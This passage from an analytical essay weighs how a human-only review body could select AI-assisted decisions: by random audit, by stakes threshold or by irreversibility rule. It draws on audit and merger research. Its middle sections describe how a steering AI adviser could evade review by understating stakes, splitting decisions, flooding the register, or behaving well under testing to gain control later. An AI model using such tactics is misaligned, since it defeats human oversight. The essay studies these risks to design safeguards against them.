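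Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the Brazilian audit office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points, and the share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. But when Ferrali and Kim studied officials below the mayor in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, the only short-run improvement they detected was in managerial practices, and only in very corrupt municipalities.

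So audits can change behaviour, but the effects were moderate and the audit rates were far higher than the body could manage. The chance of being audited in a single Brazilian draw was 130 times the body's audit rate. Brazilian prosecutors could also use the auditors' reports to put mayors on trial, and a conviction could keep a mayor out of office for at least five years. Olken built test roads to learn how much material honest builders lose, but no comparable test is possible for immigration policy.

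Chile's experience is a warning about what reviewers check. Its comptroller's office chose some of the public bodies it audited partly by a secret score. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, compared bodies just above the score's cutoffs with similar ones just below. Those just above were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited in 2011 and 2012. They also put about seven to nine percentage points less of their spending through open auctions, and correspondingly more through contracts with a supplier they picked themselves, although the government had been urging them to do the opposite. More than half of the shift relied on claims of an emergency, which buyers are known to overuse.

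The likely reason is that the auditors' checklist had 53 checks aimed especially at auctions and between four and seven for direct contracts, so an official who ran an auction had many more chances to make a recorded mistake. Similarly, if the body finds more faults in an assisted conclusion with forty pages of reasoning than in one with a single paragraph, people will learn to write down less of their reasoning. Gerardino and colleagues suggest checking the same number of steps in each procedure, or looking harder at the reason given for using the simpler one. The body could treat missing reasons as a fault and penalise small errors in a full record only lightly.

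### Ways around the lottery

Whoever runs the draw could cheat, but this is the easiest problem to solve. The organisers close the register and publish a copy, then generate random numbers in public and use them in a published formula to select entries, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Brazil held its draws alongside the national lottery. The draw has to come after people have reached their conclusions, because an adviser that knew which cases the body would review could behave well in those and steer the rest.

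A much harder problem is that the lottery can select only what is on the register. A person who doesn't want a review can keep his conclusion off the register by saying that he reached it without AI, and he may believe this. Few of the analysts in Anthropic's trial credited the agent for its arguments. An adviser can also persuade an official that there is nothing to decide, leaving no conclusion to register. Election auditors can compare their manifest with the number of votes, but there is no independent count of moral and political conclusions to compare with the register.

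The best reply is to register every decision of certain kinds, such as laws, court rulings, hospital policies and public contracts, whether or not AI was involved. Investigators could then test whether the register is complete by collecting, say, 200 decisions from council minutes and newspapers and looking them up. If 50 were absent, the register was probably omitting about a quarter of such decisions. People who lose out from a decision may also report omissions, though they seem to do so mainly when their own money is at stake. When Olken had invitations to village accountability meetings handed out, attendance rose by about 40%. Missing wages fell, but missing materials did not, even though materials were a much larger part of the cost.

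A random audit of official decisions leaves out what citizens conclude in private, including how they decide to vote. A complete register of those conclusions would give the government a list of everyone's political opinions, which is more dangerous than most steering by advisers. If advisers mainly influence voters, the audit will detect that influence late or never.

People can also manipulate what counts as one conclusion. If someone bundles a steered judgement with fifty harmless ones, a panel with four days for the whole entry has well under an hour for each. Bundling can prevent effective review even when nobody intends it to. In Indonesia, some villages combined their road accounts with those of other projects, such as a school, and Olken had to drop those villages because the engineers couldn't measure the parts separately.

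The reverse trick is to fill the register with trivial entries. Suppose that 10,000 of a million conclusions are steered, and advisers add nine million harmless ones. The steered share drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that a sample of 100 includes a steered conclusion drops from 63% to about 10%. A register of legally defined acts is harder to inflate than a register of opinions. Organisers could also pick a whole institution or adviser at random, as Brazil did with municipalities, and examine several of its decisions.

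Small units have an advantage, however. Election auditors learn more from 100 single ballots drawn across a state than from 100 ballots out of one box. Stark (2023) calculated that Georgia's 2022 audit, which tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards, could have used about 1,300 with a different method. This suggests that the body should conduct many short reviews if it wants to estimate how common steering is, although those reviews would be too shallow for the difficult questions.

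Even a perfect register could fail to reveal a slight bias in every conclusion. Suppose an adviser tips evenly balanced choices so that 55% go its way. Each choice looks reasonable on its own, and chance alone could easily produce 55 out of 100. To have an 80% chance of detecting this bias at the usual 5% significance level, the body would need about 780 comparable cases, or eight years of work. A 60% bias would take about 190 cases. These figures assume that everyone knows the choices would otherwise have split evenly. Anthropic's researchers could arrange that with a coin toss, but the body can't.

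It can use its own answers as the baseline instead. Suppose it disagrees with 30 of the 100 assisted conclusions in a year, each time for reasons that an honest person could reject. If the disagreements have nothing in common, about half should lean each way on any given issue, such as whether to favour companies or their workers. If 22 of the 30 lean the same way, the body has good evidence of a systematic difference, because chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 2% of the time. It would have this evidence even if it couldn't identify any particular conclusion as steered. Somebody would still have to find the cause, which might be the body's own prejudices or an adviser that corrects a common human mistake. The people looking for patterns should also say in advance which ones they will test, because if they check enough issues they will find a pattern by chance. This seems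 to me the most valuable use of a random docket, and it only works if nobody has picked the cases.

That leaves the person who steers only a few conclusions and chooses valuable ones. The natural answer is to give important entries a larger chance in the lottery. Suppose 10,000 conclusions each matter 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, and that the 100 steered conclusions are among them. If the chance of selection is proportional to importance, each draw picks a steered conclusion with probability

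$$\frac{100 \times 1{,}000}{10{,}000 \times 1{,}000 + 990{,}000} \approx 0.9\%,$$

and 100 draws include at least one about 60% of the time, compared with 1% in an unweighted lottery. With 30% recognition, the chance of catching one is 24%. Weighting also makes it less worthwhile to fill the register with trivia, as trivial entries would carry little weight. But now somebody has to estimate importance, and a person who can get a conclusion marked as minor has found a way to influence the lottery after all. A threshold of stakes depends on the same estimate, although a conclusion that someone has wrongly marked as minor at least keeps a small chance in a weighted lottery.

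## Should it decide only the questions with the highest stakes?

A lottery fills most of the body's 100 places with minor questions, and even a weighted lottery leaves out many important ones. Under a *stakes threshold*, every question whose estimated stakes are above a set level must go to the body. A question's stakes are the difference a good or bad answer would make to lives, money, freedom or anything else people care about.

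### What a threshold could gain

The case for a threshold depends on how unevenly stakes are spread. Assume that they follow a Pareto distribution, a curve that economists use for large fortunes and insurers for large losses, and that the top 20% of questions hold 80% of the total. In a Pareto distribution, the top fraction $p$ of questions holds a share $p^k$ of all the stakes. Solving $0.2^k = 0.8$ gives $k \approx 0.139$, so the top 100 questions in a million hold

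$$0.0001^{0.139} \approx 28\%.$$

A random set of 100 questions would hold 0.01% of the total stakes on average. A threshold of about 390 times the stakes of an average question would admit exactly the top 100.

Nobody has measured how the stakes of moral and political questions are distributed, so the 80% figure is a guess. If the top 20% of questions held 60% of the total stakes, the top 100 questions would hold about 5%. If the top 20% held 90%, the top 100 would hold about 55%. Even the lower figure is more than 500 times the lottery's share.

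These figures assume that someone can rank the questions correctly by their stakes. The table shows what happens when the estimates of those stakes are wrong. The errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and are independent of the true stakes. In the row for tenfold errors, about a third of estimates are more than ten times too high or too low.

| Typical error in estimated stakes | Share of all stakes that reaches the body | How many of the true top 100 it gets |
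|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 100 |
| Threefold | 25% | 52 |
| Tenfold | 18% | 18 |
| Hundredfold | 7% | 2 |

When estimates of the stakes are off by a factor of ten, the body misses 82 of the 100 most important questions, but the questions it does decide still carry about two thirds of the stakes that a perfect ranking would have sent it. This is because a few enormous questions account for much of the total, and they often stay above the threshold even when they are badly underestimated. So even with honest mistakes this large, choosing questions by threshold works far better than choosing them by lottery.

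Dishonest mistakes do much more damage than honest ones. Someone who has steered a conclusion with 1,000 times the average stakes only has to understate those stakes by a factor of 2.6 to get it below the threshold. If honest estimates are often wrong by a factor of three, nobody could show that the person lied. If everyone who steers conclusions does this, the docket could hold a quarter of all the stakes but no steered conclusions, and the rule would fail the harm test completely.

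A fixed threshold also has trouble with the load test. If a crisis doubled the stakes of every question, or if people gradually came to double their estimates, about 220 questions would exceed the threshold instead of 100. The body could instead take the top 100 each year, but nobody would know which questions those were until the year was over.

### Numbers and judgement

Governments use numerical thresholds where they have something to count. American companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the antitrust authorities and wait before completing it. The economist Thomas Wollmann puts the current threshold at $134 million in *How to Get Away with Merger*. Many countries require an open auction for public contracts above a set value. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$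 arithmetic operations.

The AI Act's threshold measures the computing power used to train a model, which is only loosely related to harm, since developers can also make a model more capable without more training compute. The Act therefore lets a developer above the threshold argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and lets the European Commission classify models below it as systemic risks. The Commission can also change the threshold. A threshold for ordinary cases that officials can override in unusual ones would be a sensible design for an unassisted body too.

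Deciding what a threshold should count is harder for moral and political questions. A small rise in sales tax affects everyone slightly, whereas a rule about when hospitals may withdraw life support affects few people but matters enormously to them. To compare the two, someone has to decide how much a life or a freedom is worth relative to money. That is itself a moral question, and AI advisers may already have influenced the answer.

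Courts have developed thresholds that rely on judgement instead. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an American government agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from making power companies shift away from coal. A year later it relied partly on the doctrine to strike down the cancellation of about $430 billion of student debt. The court has never named a figure at which a question becomes major. Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented in both cases, accused the majority of using the doctrine to escape the text of the law.

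Germany's Federal Constitutional Court holds that parliament, not the administration, must decide all essential matters, especially those that affect fundamental rights. In 1978 it treated the choice for or against nuclear power as one of these matters. In 2003 it ruled that the state of Baden-Württemberg could not reject a teacher for wearing a headscarf unless the state parliament had passed a law on the subject. Hardly any money was at stake in the teacher's case, so a financial threshold would not have reserved it for parliament.

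Both doctrines settle who must decide a question and leave the answer open, as a jurisdiction rule does. Nobody can avoid them just by changing a figure on a form. But it is hard to predict which questions will count as major or essential, or to control the number of cases, and a great deal depends on who makes the judgement.

### How people evade thresholds

In 2001 the United States raised its threshold for merger notification from about $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, studied how companies responded. He compared newly exempt mergers with larger ones that companies still had to report and, within each group, compared mergers between competitors with other mergers to account for any general boom in deals. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. The paper's online appendix (2018) puts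 the increase at about 324 mergers a year.

The authorities could still challenge an exempt merger if they heard about it, since the change affected only the duty to report. But companies then became more secretive. Wollmann found in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that by 2011 the number of mergers with an undisclosed price had grown by nearly 50% relative to those with a published one. A threshold for the unassisted body could have the same effect, because people who stay below it have a reason not to publicise their decisions.

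In *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) objects that more mergers don't necessarily mean more harm. Wollmann's study used industry categories much broader than real markets, and he acknowledged that his data couldn't show whether the extra mergers were anticompetitive.

*How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann's later paper on kidney dialysis, partly answers this by showing that the price of a deal was a poor guide to how much harm it could do. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week, so they use clinics near home, and a town may have only two, each worth $3 million to $5 million. When companies had to report a purchase that would leave a local market highly concentrated, the authorities made them give up the clinic in nearly 90% of cases. When such a purchase was exempt from reporting, they almost never did, even if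 it created a monopoly. After exempt purchases that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by two percentage points from 86%.

Some companies also seem to keep their deals just small enough to avoid notification. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below the American threshold. Negotiators' preference for round numbers can also produce such clusters. Wollmann's appendix counts 293 deals at exactly $50 million, but ten or fewer in each nearby $100,000-wide band. American law also forbids companies to manipulate a deal's value to avoid notification.

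Evasion is easier when the figure is a forecast. Czech officials estimate the value of a public contract before they look for a supplier. Until July 2006, they normally had to let any firm compete. A reform then allowed them to invite at least five firms they chose if the estimate was below a limit, which was 20 million crowns (about $1 million) for construction. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) compared estimates from before and after the reform to separate the effect of the limit from the usual tendency to choose round numbers.

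An earlier draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), gives figures from more than 45,000 procurements between 2005 and 2010. In the last 750,000 crowns below the construction limit, there were about 580 more contracts than a smooth distribution would predict, or roughly four times the expected number. Palguta and Pertold found a smaller effect when they used the pre-reform distribution as the baseline, with 156% more construction contracts in the last 250,000 crowns below the limit. Clustering was weaker for goods, probably because officials have less freedom when estimating the price of a standard product than the cost of a building.

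The published version also reports that manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to firms that could hide their owners. The Czech government halved the construction limit in 2012, according to a policy study by Palguta and Pertold (2016). This put more contracts under the stricter rules, but officials could still keep contracts just below the new limit.

Officials can get a contract under a limit by lowering its estimate or dividing it into several smaller contracts, and it is often hard to tell which they have done. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, studied this in Colombia, where similar public bodies face different limits because the law groups them by budget. Only splitting increases the number of contracts. Ivars and Olave Cruz conclude that officials mainly lowered estimates at the smaller of two limits and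 seem to have relied mainly on splitting at the larger one. Their model suggests this is because every extra contract takes work, so splitting is worthwhile only if the parts are still fairly big.

They also found almost no harm around the smaller limit. The number of bidders didn't fall, and the government paid somewhat less. Colombian officials had to hold an auction whether a contract was above or below that limit, so they couldn't simply give it to a friend. Many may just have wanted to avoid a slow procedure. People would have the same innocent motive for avoiding an unassisted body that takes months to answer, so a screener would find it hard to pick out the few who had something to hide.

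### What an AI adviser could do

In a merger, the buyer and seller have to agree on a real price, and changing it costs one of them money. An estimate of moral or political stakes is more like a Czech official's forecast. An AI adviser that helps write both the conclusion and the estimate of its importance can steer the conclusion while keeping the estimate below the threshold. It could do this without stating anything false, for example by counting the patients a policy affects this year and leaving out those it will affect later.

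Splitting a decision is also easier with an adviser. In the running example, a national policy with 2,000 times the average stakes is above the threshold of 390, but six regional policies with 333 times the average each are all below it. An adviser could draft the six versions in minutes and give each a different title and rationale. Separate small decisions can also have the same combined effect without anyone planning it, which is a harder problem because there is no original decision to reassemble.

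Someone could also overstate trivial matters to fill the docket. If the body takes the 100 questions with the highest estimated stakes, 50 inflated ones would displace the lower half of the real top 100. But the upper half accounts for 25% of all the stakes, and the full 100 for only 28%. The tactic would do much more damage if the body took cases in order of arrival. It could also work well for someone who wants to keep out a particular question, such as the one ranked 80th. At €340,000 a case, the body would spend €17 million on the 50 trivial ones.

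Finally, an average can hide a small chance of disaster. Count the stakes of an average question as one unit, so that a year's million conclusions add up to a million units. Now take a proposal with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing three million units of harm, three times the combined stakes of everything else that year. Its expected harm is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 3{,}000{,}000 = 300,$$

which is below the threshold. An adviser could report this figure quite truthfully and leave out the disaster. Or it could put the chance at 1 in 100,000, which would reduce the expected harm to 30. If the disaster has never happened before, nobody has a record that could prove the lower estimate wrong.

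### Possible replies and their costs

**Joining related decisions** is the obvious way to counter splitting. EU merger law, for example, treats several deals between the same parties within two years as one. Ivars and Olave Cruz detected split contracts by looking for contracts from the same buyer that were similar in type, date, value and duration. A screener could search the register the same way, but someone who expects this can vary the wording and dates or have a different official sign each part.

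Joining decisions also has no natural stopping point, because nearly every health policy is related to every other. If the screener joins too many, the body gets a question about the whole health service that it can't answer well in 20 days, and all the smaller decisions have to wait for it. It seems best to join decisions only if they have a common author or adviser and would make little sense separately.

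**An unannounced threshold** would make it harder to aim just below the line. Organisers could draw a number at random between 200 and 600 times the average stakes and keep it secret until people had registered their conclusions. But the workload would be unpredictable, ranging from about 60 to about 215 questions. Someone might also leak the threshold, and if it stayed the same for long, an adviser with many users could work it out from the questions the body took. Organisers could draw a new threshold for every question, but that would recreate a lottery weighted by stakes, and the body would miss some important questions by chance.

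People also have a legitimate interest in knowing whether a decision is final. In 2021 the European Commission began encouraging national authorities to refer mergers to it that were too small to meet their own thresholds for review. One such merger was the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, which develops cancer tests. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in that case that the Commission couldn't accept referrals from countries that had no power to review the deal themselves. The court stressed that companies must be able to tell in advance whether a merger needs approval.

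**Reopening cases** would let the body take up a question later if someone had understated its stakes. This would discourage blatant understatement, especially if the person responsible also faced a penalty. But by the time anyone notices, other people may have built their plans around the decision. Before 1976, American companies merged quietly and then dragged out the court case, because a completed merger is hard to undo. Stapp cites El Paso Natural Gas, which bought its only potential rival in a market, leading to a legal fight that lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

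A case can also be reopened only if somebody finds it. American authorities have always been free to challenge exempt mergers, but they almost never did so in the dialysis industry. A public register that includes decisions below the threshold would help, and so would giving the people affected a right to complain. A time limit of perhaps five years, except in cases of deliberate deception, would give everyone else some certainty that a decision is final. Each reopened case would still take one of the body's 100 places.

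**A second threshold for the worst case** would catch disasters hidden in an average. People would have to report the worst plausible outcome as well as the expected one, and a question would go to the body if either was too large. Almost any policy could conceivably lead to a catastrophe, so the rule needs a minimum probability for what counts as "plausible", and people can then argue that their own risk is just below it. A minimum of 1 in 100,000 would at least send the proposal above to the body unless someone understated its risk more than tenfold.

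None of these replies makes evasion impossible, and all of them give the screener more discretion, which a numerical threshold was supposed to limit. They might still be worthwhile, because the threshold starts with a large advantage over the lottery. Even if they brought only one in ten steered high-stakes conclusions before the body, it would probably prevent far more harm than it could by deciding 100 random cases.

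### Is the body any good at the biggest questions?

A more serious objection is that an unassisted body may handle the most important questions worst. They are often technical and urgent, like the response to a new pandemic, or so unfamiliar that ordinary experience is little help. The harm test gives each question a benefit of $p_i h_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the chance that the body notices and corrects steering. If $d_i$ is small for the biggest questions, the threshold loses some of its advantage, but that advantage is large. An average question in the top 100 has about 2,800 times the stakes of a random one, so the body would still do more good by deciding the top questions even if it were 100 times worse at noticing and correcting steering on them.

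The calculation looks very different once it includes the body's own mistakes. Let $e$ be the chance that the body overturns a sound conclusion, and assume that this does as much harm as leaving a steered one in place. If its rulings bind, the expected benefit of reviewing a question is

$$h\,[\,p\,d - (1-p)\,e\,],$$

which is positive only if $e$ is less than $pd/(1-p)$. If 1% of conclusions are steered and the body corrects 30% of those, it must overturn fewer than one in 330 sound conclusions, or it will do more harm than good. Few groups of people are that reliable on a hard question. If 20% of the biggest conclusions are steered, which is conceivable because they are the most valuable targets, the body can afford to overturn about one sound conclusion in 13.

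This condition applies to a random audit too, but the body's mistakes there mostly concern minor matters, while with a threshold they all concern important ones. The body could reduce the damage by sending a conclusion back with its reasons instead of replacing it, though this would cause some delay. If it only advises, people can ignore it whether it is right or wrong.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog takes the objection much further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post for Forethought's newsletter (June 2026). The post argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their values in response to good arguments. Such AIs could be more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and quick enough to cope with very rapid technological change.

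The argument also relies on Bentham's Bulldog's view that nearly all the value of the future may depend on a few hard moral questions that philosophers still disagree about, such as whether adding people whose lives are only slightly good makes the world better. If that is right, the stakes are even more concentrated than in the Pareto calculation, and a threshold would give exactly these questions to people who are unlikely to answer them correctly.

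Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think it would be enough for AIs to advise while humans keep a veto. Giving an amateur a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would only make him play worse. People would also tend to reject the advice they most need, because the moral errors that remain are the ones they are least willing to correct. For example, most people would probably ignore AIs that recommended drastic action to reduce the suffering of wild animals.

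The post sets six conditions for a handoff:

- **Alignment:** there is strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** they really try to find moral truths and are good at it.
- **No lock-in:** they remain willing to revise their values.
- **Coherence:** their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- **Intelligence:** they are capable enough for the decisions in question, and vastly superior to humans before they take over most decisions.
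- **Testing:** they have already done well with lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company.

Before a full handoff, humans should also spend a period making the high-stakes decisions in consultation with AI. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that giving control to a misaligned AI would be extremely bad, and suggests that an early handoff should be legally reversible.

If all six conditions clearly held, the argument against a human veto would be strong. In the formula, $p$ would be close to zero, so even a small rate of mistakes by the body would outweigh its benefits. Someone who thinks that people have a right to govern themselves, even if they do it less well, could still disagree, though Bentham's Bulldog replies that this right is controversial and that the difference in outcomes could be enormous. But the unassisted body is meant for the case where nobody can verify these conditions.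 We know that Carlsen is good at chess because he has won thousands of games with clear results. There is no such record for moral decisions, and an AI could argue well while pursuing something else. A better comparison is a brilliant player who may have bet on his opponent. Giving an amateur a veto over his moves would still be a crude safeguard, but it might stop him from deliberately giving away his queen.

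Testing on lower-stakes decisions doesn't fully solve this problem. As Pistillo and colleagues point out, models have become better at recognising tests, and a model with hidden aims would have good reason to run a company honestly if that led to control over much more. Bentham's Bulldog also proposes other evidence, such as consistently good behaviour in important situations where an AI could misbehave, and research that reads a model's motives from its internal workings. The post suggests requiring leading models from several companies to agree, too. That would help if one company had corrupted its model, but not if all the models shared the same mistake.

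The disagreement is therefore mostly about how small $p$ is and whether anyone can know. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to find out fairly soon after advanced AI arrives whether they have solved alignment. If that is right, a society could raise the threshold gradually as the evidence improves and leave more of the large questions to AI. Until then, a threshold makes most sense for important questions that people can understand in a few weeks and that don't need an answer within days. The decision to hand over power is clearly above any threshold. It would be odd to settle it on the AIs' own advice, although an unassisted body would need a lot of help from human experts to judge the technical evidence.

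## Should irreversible decisions need its approval?

A stakes threshold treats two equally important decisions alike, even if people could easily reverse one of them. An irreversibility rule would require the body's approval for decisions that nobody could undo. The rule is meant to prevent *lock-in*, a state of affairs that later generations can't change, or can change only with extreme difficulty.

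The main argument for requiring the body's approval for irreversible decisions is that people eventually correct many bad decisions without its help. Suppose an adviser steers a government into a policy that does 10 units of harm a year. If people discover the mistake after five years and reversing it does another 20 units of harm, the total is 70 units. If nobody can reverse it, a century of the policy does 1,000 units of harm. A newer model, a whistleblower or experience may expose the steering in either case, but by then it is too late to stop an irreversible policy.

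The body's own mistakes also tend to do less damage under this rule. The earlier limit of one sound conclusion overturned in 330 applies when such a mistake does as much harm as leaving a steered conclusion in place. But if the body wrongly refuses an irreversible step, people can usually propose it again next year. If a mistaken refusal does only a tenth as much harm as a steered approval, the limit rises to about one sound proposal refused in 33.

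### The value of waiting

In 1974, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Arrow and Fisher, and work by the French economist Claude Henry showed that people facing an irreversible decision should give extra weight to keeping the choice open if they expect to know more later. This extra value is called *quasi-option value*. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government knows roughly what the crops would be worth, but not what the forest might turn out to be worth, for instance because its species contain valuable genetic information. If the government waits, it can still clear the forest later, but it can't undo the clearing.

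For a numerical example, suppose that an irreversible step brings a gain of 100 with probability 0.6 and a loss of 100 with probability 0.4. Acting now is worth

$$0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 100 = 20.$$

Now suppose that waiting costs 10 and reveals which case holds. People will then act only in the good case, so waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 0 - 10 = 50.$$

This result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. If waiting cost nothing, it would be worth 60, or 40 more than acting now, so acting now is better once the delay costs more than 40. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) separates the value of learning for someone who has kept the choice open (40 here) from the net advantage of waiting (30). He uses the name quasi-option value only for the value of learning, while the OECD uses it for the net advantage.

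Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something. Otherwise they face the same odds as before and have lost 10. It is unclear how much learning is worth in practice, because few researchers have measured it. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than other questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, however, the chance to spend a year learning more was worth over 75% of the average amount people would pay for the clean-up.

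### What would a slow body learn?

In the example, waiting reveals the truth. A deliberation only produces an opinion, which may be wrong. Suppose the body judges correctly with probability $a$, whichever case holds, and people follow its advice. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times 100a - 0.4 \times 100(1-a) - 10 = 100a - 50,$$

which is more than 20 only if the body is right more than 70% of the time. For a question with several defensible answers, nobody could show that it meets this standard. Speed matters too. If delay costs 5 units a month, even a perfectly reliable body has to answer within eight months, and the French climate convention took nine.

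A delay gives people new evidence as well as the body's own opinion. In nine months, researchers can run a trial in one region, another country can try the policy, and someone who knows about the steering may come forward. The body doesn't have to discover any of this itself, as long as it keeps the choice open until the evidence arrives. Perhaps it should usually respond to an irreversible proposal by postponing it and naming the question the delay is supposed to answer. If nobody can say what evidence would change the decision, further delay is probably a waste. This is most likely with purely moral questions, where there may be no result to wait for.

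### What counts as irreversible?

In one sense, every decision is irreversible. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that a person who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get the afternoon back. If every decision that is irreversible in this sense needed approval, all 1,000,000 conclusions in the running example would need it, and the body could decide only 100 of them.

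A strict rule could cover only what is impossible to undo, such as an execution or the extinction of a species. A broader rule could also cover changes that people could undo only at an unreasonable cost, such as a motorway through the middle of a city, and losses that nothing can make up for. For example, a state can release an innocent prisoner and pay him, but it can't give him back ten years of his life. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if whatever people can do is not enough. His earlier paper explains that such losses need not be infinitely valuable, just different in kind from what people might offer in exchange.

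Literal impossibility is the hardest of these to disguise, but many trivial acts are literally impossible to undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how people and AI agents should hand tasks to each other, gives deleting a database, executing a financial trade and sending an external email as examples of irreversible tasks. It recommends controlling these more tightly than reversible tasks such as drafting an email, with stricter "liability firebreaks" (points where someone has to take responsibility before the work continues) and clearer lines of authority. It also warns that a steep hierarchy can stop junior members from raising concerns, a problem first studied in aviation. These controls make sense for software that can pause and ask a supervisor, but a body that decides 100 questions a year can't approve emails.

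Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI* that most AI systems aim for the best expected result and treat a decision as a single calculation, so they undervalue the chance to act differently later and commit too early. This is a reason to expect bad advice about irreversible steps in particular. The argument is theoretical rather than experimental, and a developer could presumably train a model to value flexibility. But if Li is right, an adviser with no hidden aims could still rush its users into permanent commitments.

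The cost of reversing a decision is a more useful standard, although it is a matter of degree. An online essay, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, proposes measuring reversibility by how far the effects would fade if people stopped sustaining them, and how far people could reverse them if they tried. A workable rule might require the body's approval for important decisions that people couldn't reverse within 20 years, or could reverse only at several times the original cost. Someone would still have to forecast that cost, and anyone who wants to avoid needing the body's approval has a reason to forecast a low one. Judging whether anything could make up for a loss is harder still, because that is a moral question.

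Inaction can also be irreversible. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a government that waits for better evidence about climate change may lose the chance to prevent the damage. Sunstein contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn", which can preserve more flexibility in such cases. But money spent on cutting emissions may also be impossible to recover. If only action needed approval, the rule would favour whoever profits from delay. The body should therefore compare the permanent losses from acting with those from waiting.

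### Objections from the debate about the long reflection

The long reflection would also require people to postpone irreversible steps, but for centuries instead of months and on every subject at once. Several objections to it apply to the smaller proposal too.

In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson argues that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small local choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. He argues that preventing this for centuries would take coordination so strong and intrusive that it would deserve to be called "world government". He adds that people might come to see their static world as ideal, and that if a small group could veto any proposal to end it, it could last forever.

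Given Hanson's point about small choices, the body could review every irreversible decision and still miss much of the irreversible change. His point about vetoes also applies on a smaller scale, because a body that can refuse a step indefinitely can keep things as they are. A refusal could expire after perhaps five years unless the body gives new reasons, but a patient company or government might wait until then.

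Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that people couldn't begin such a period without taking irreversible steps. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war, for example, might require a world government or a single dominant power, and whether to create one is the kind of decision the reflection was supposed to examine. People would also have reasons to break the agreement to wait. If the first group to settle space gains a large advantage, each group will want to go first, and will have less reason to keep the agreement if it expects another group to break it.

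An unassisted body has an easier task, since it would let most things go ahead and wouldn't have to end the risk of war first. But giving it a veto over irreversible decisions is itself a constitutional change that may be hard to reverse, and somebody has to make that change before the body exists. A trial period would help. The race between countries is a more difficult problem, because if one country waits nine months for a ruling and its rival doesn't, the harm from the delay may outweigh anything learned from it. Stocker considers whether a very powerful computer could complete the reflection in days, which would ease that problem, but people might already make irreversible mistakes while building it. Its answers would also be assisted, so they couldn't replace the body's independent check.

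Stocker also doubts that there is a single answer to find. Athens had broad political participation, Sparta had compulsory military service and rule by kings and an aristocracy, and perhaps no society can have everything that was good about both. If so, waiting would never reveal which values are correct. The body could still find out which compromises people with different values would accept, and whether they still accept them after some months of thought. That knowledge is useful, but it is much less than waiting provides in the example of quasi-option value.

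Waiting can also close options, as Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) explains. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly everything people can do. Suppose that the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and each has an even chance of getting so far ahead in AI that it could take almost everything. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If both care about proportional gains, so that going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, the gamble is worth only as much to each as a guaranteed

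$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 1} = 100$$

units. An agreement to share equally would give each of them 5,000. But once one side is sure that it will win, it has no selfish reason to share. In this example, both would accept an even split only while neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning.

An agreement like this would almost certainly fall under an irreversibility rule. If one side's chance of winning rose from 50% to 95% during a nine-month deliberation, the body would have destroyed the agreement by studying it. Quasi-option value depends on people being better off when they know more, but here both sides can gain only while neither knows who will win.

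Forethought doesn't claim that such agreements are easy to enforce, and it takes seriously the worry that people would bind themselves before they are wise enough. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s, most sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders acquired most of the wealth. Among other safeguards, Forethought suggests capping what each person can commit early, at perhaps 10% of their eventual claim. The unassisted body could set such limits before anyone proposes a particular deal. Negotiators could then act quickly within the limits and would need a new ruling only to exceed them.

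### Acting first and building in stages

The simplest way to evade the rule is to act before the body decides, as American companies did with mergers before 1976. American environmental law has had the same problem. Since 1970, federal agencies planning a major project have had to describe its environmental effects, including "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". Sunstein notes that courts insist on this review before an agency makes such a commitment. In one case he cites, *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the government assessed the effects of the Makah tribe's plan to hunt grey whales only after signing an agreement to support it. An appeals court ruled that the review had come too late and told the government to start it again.

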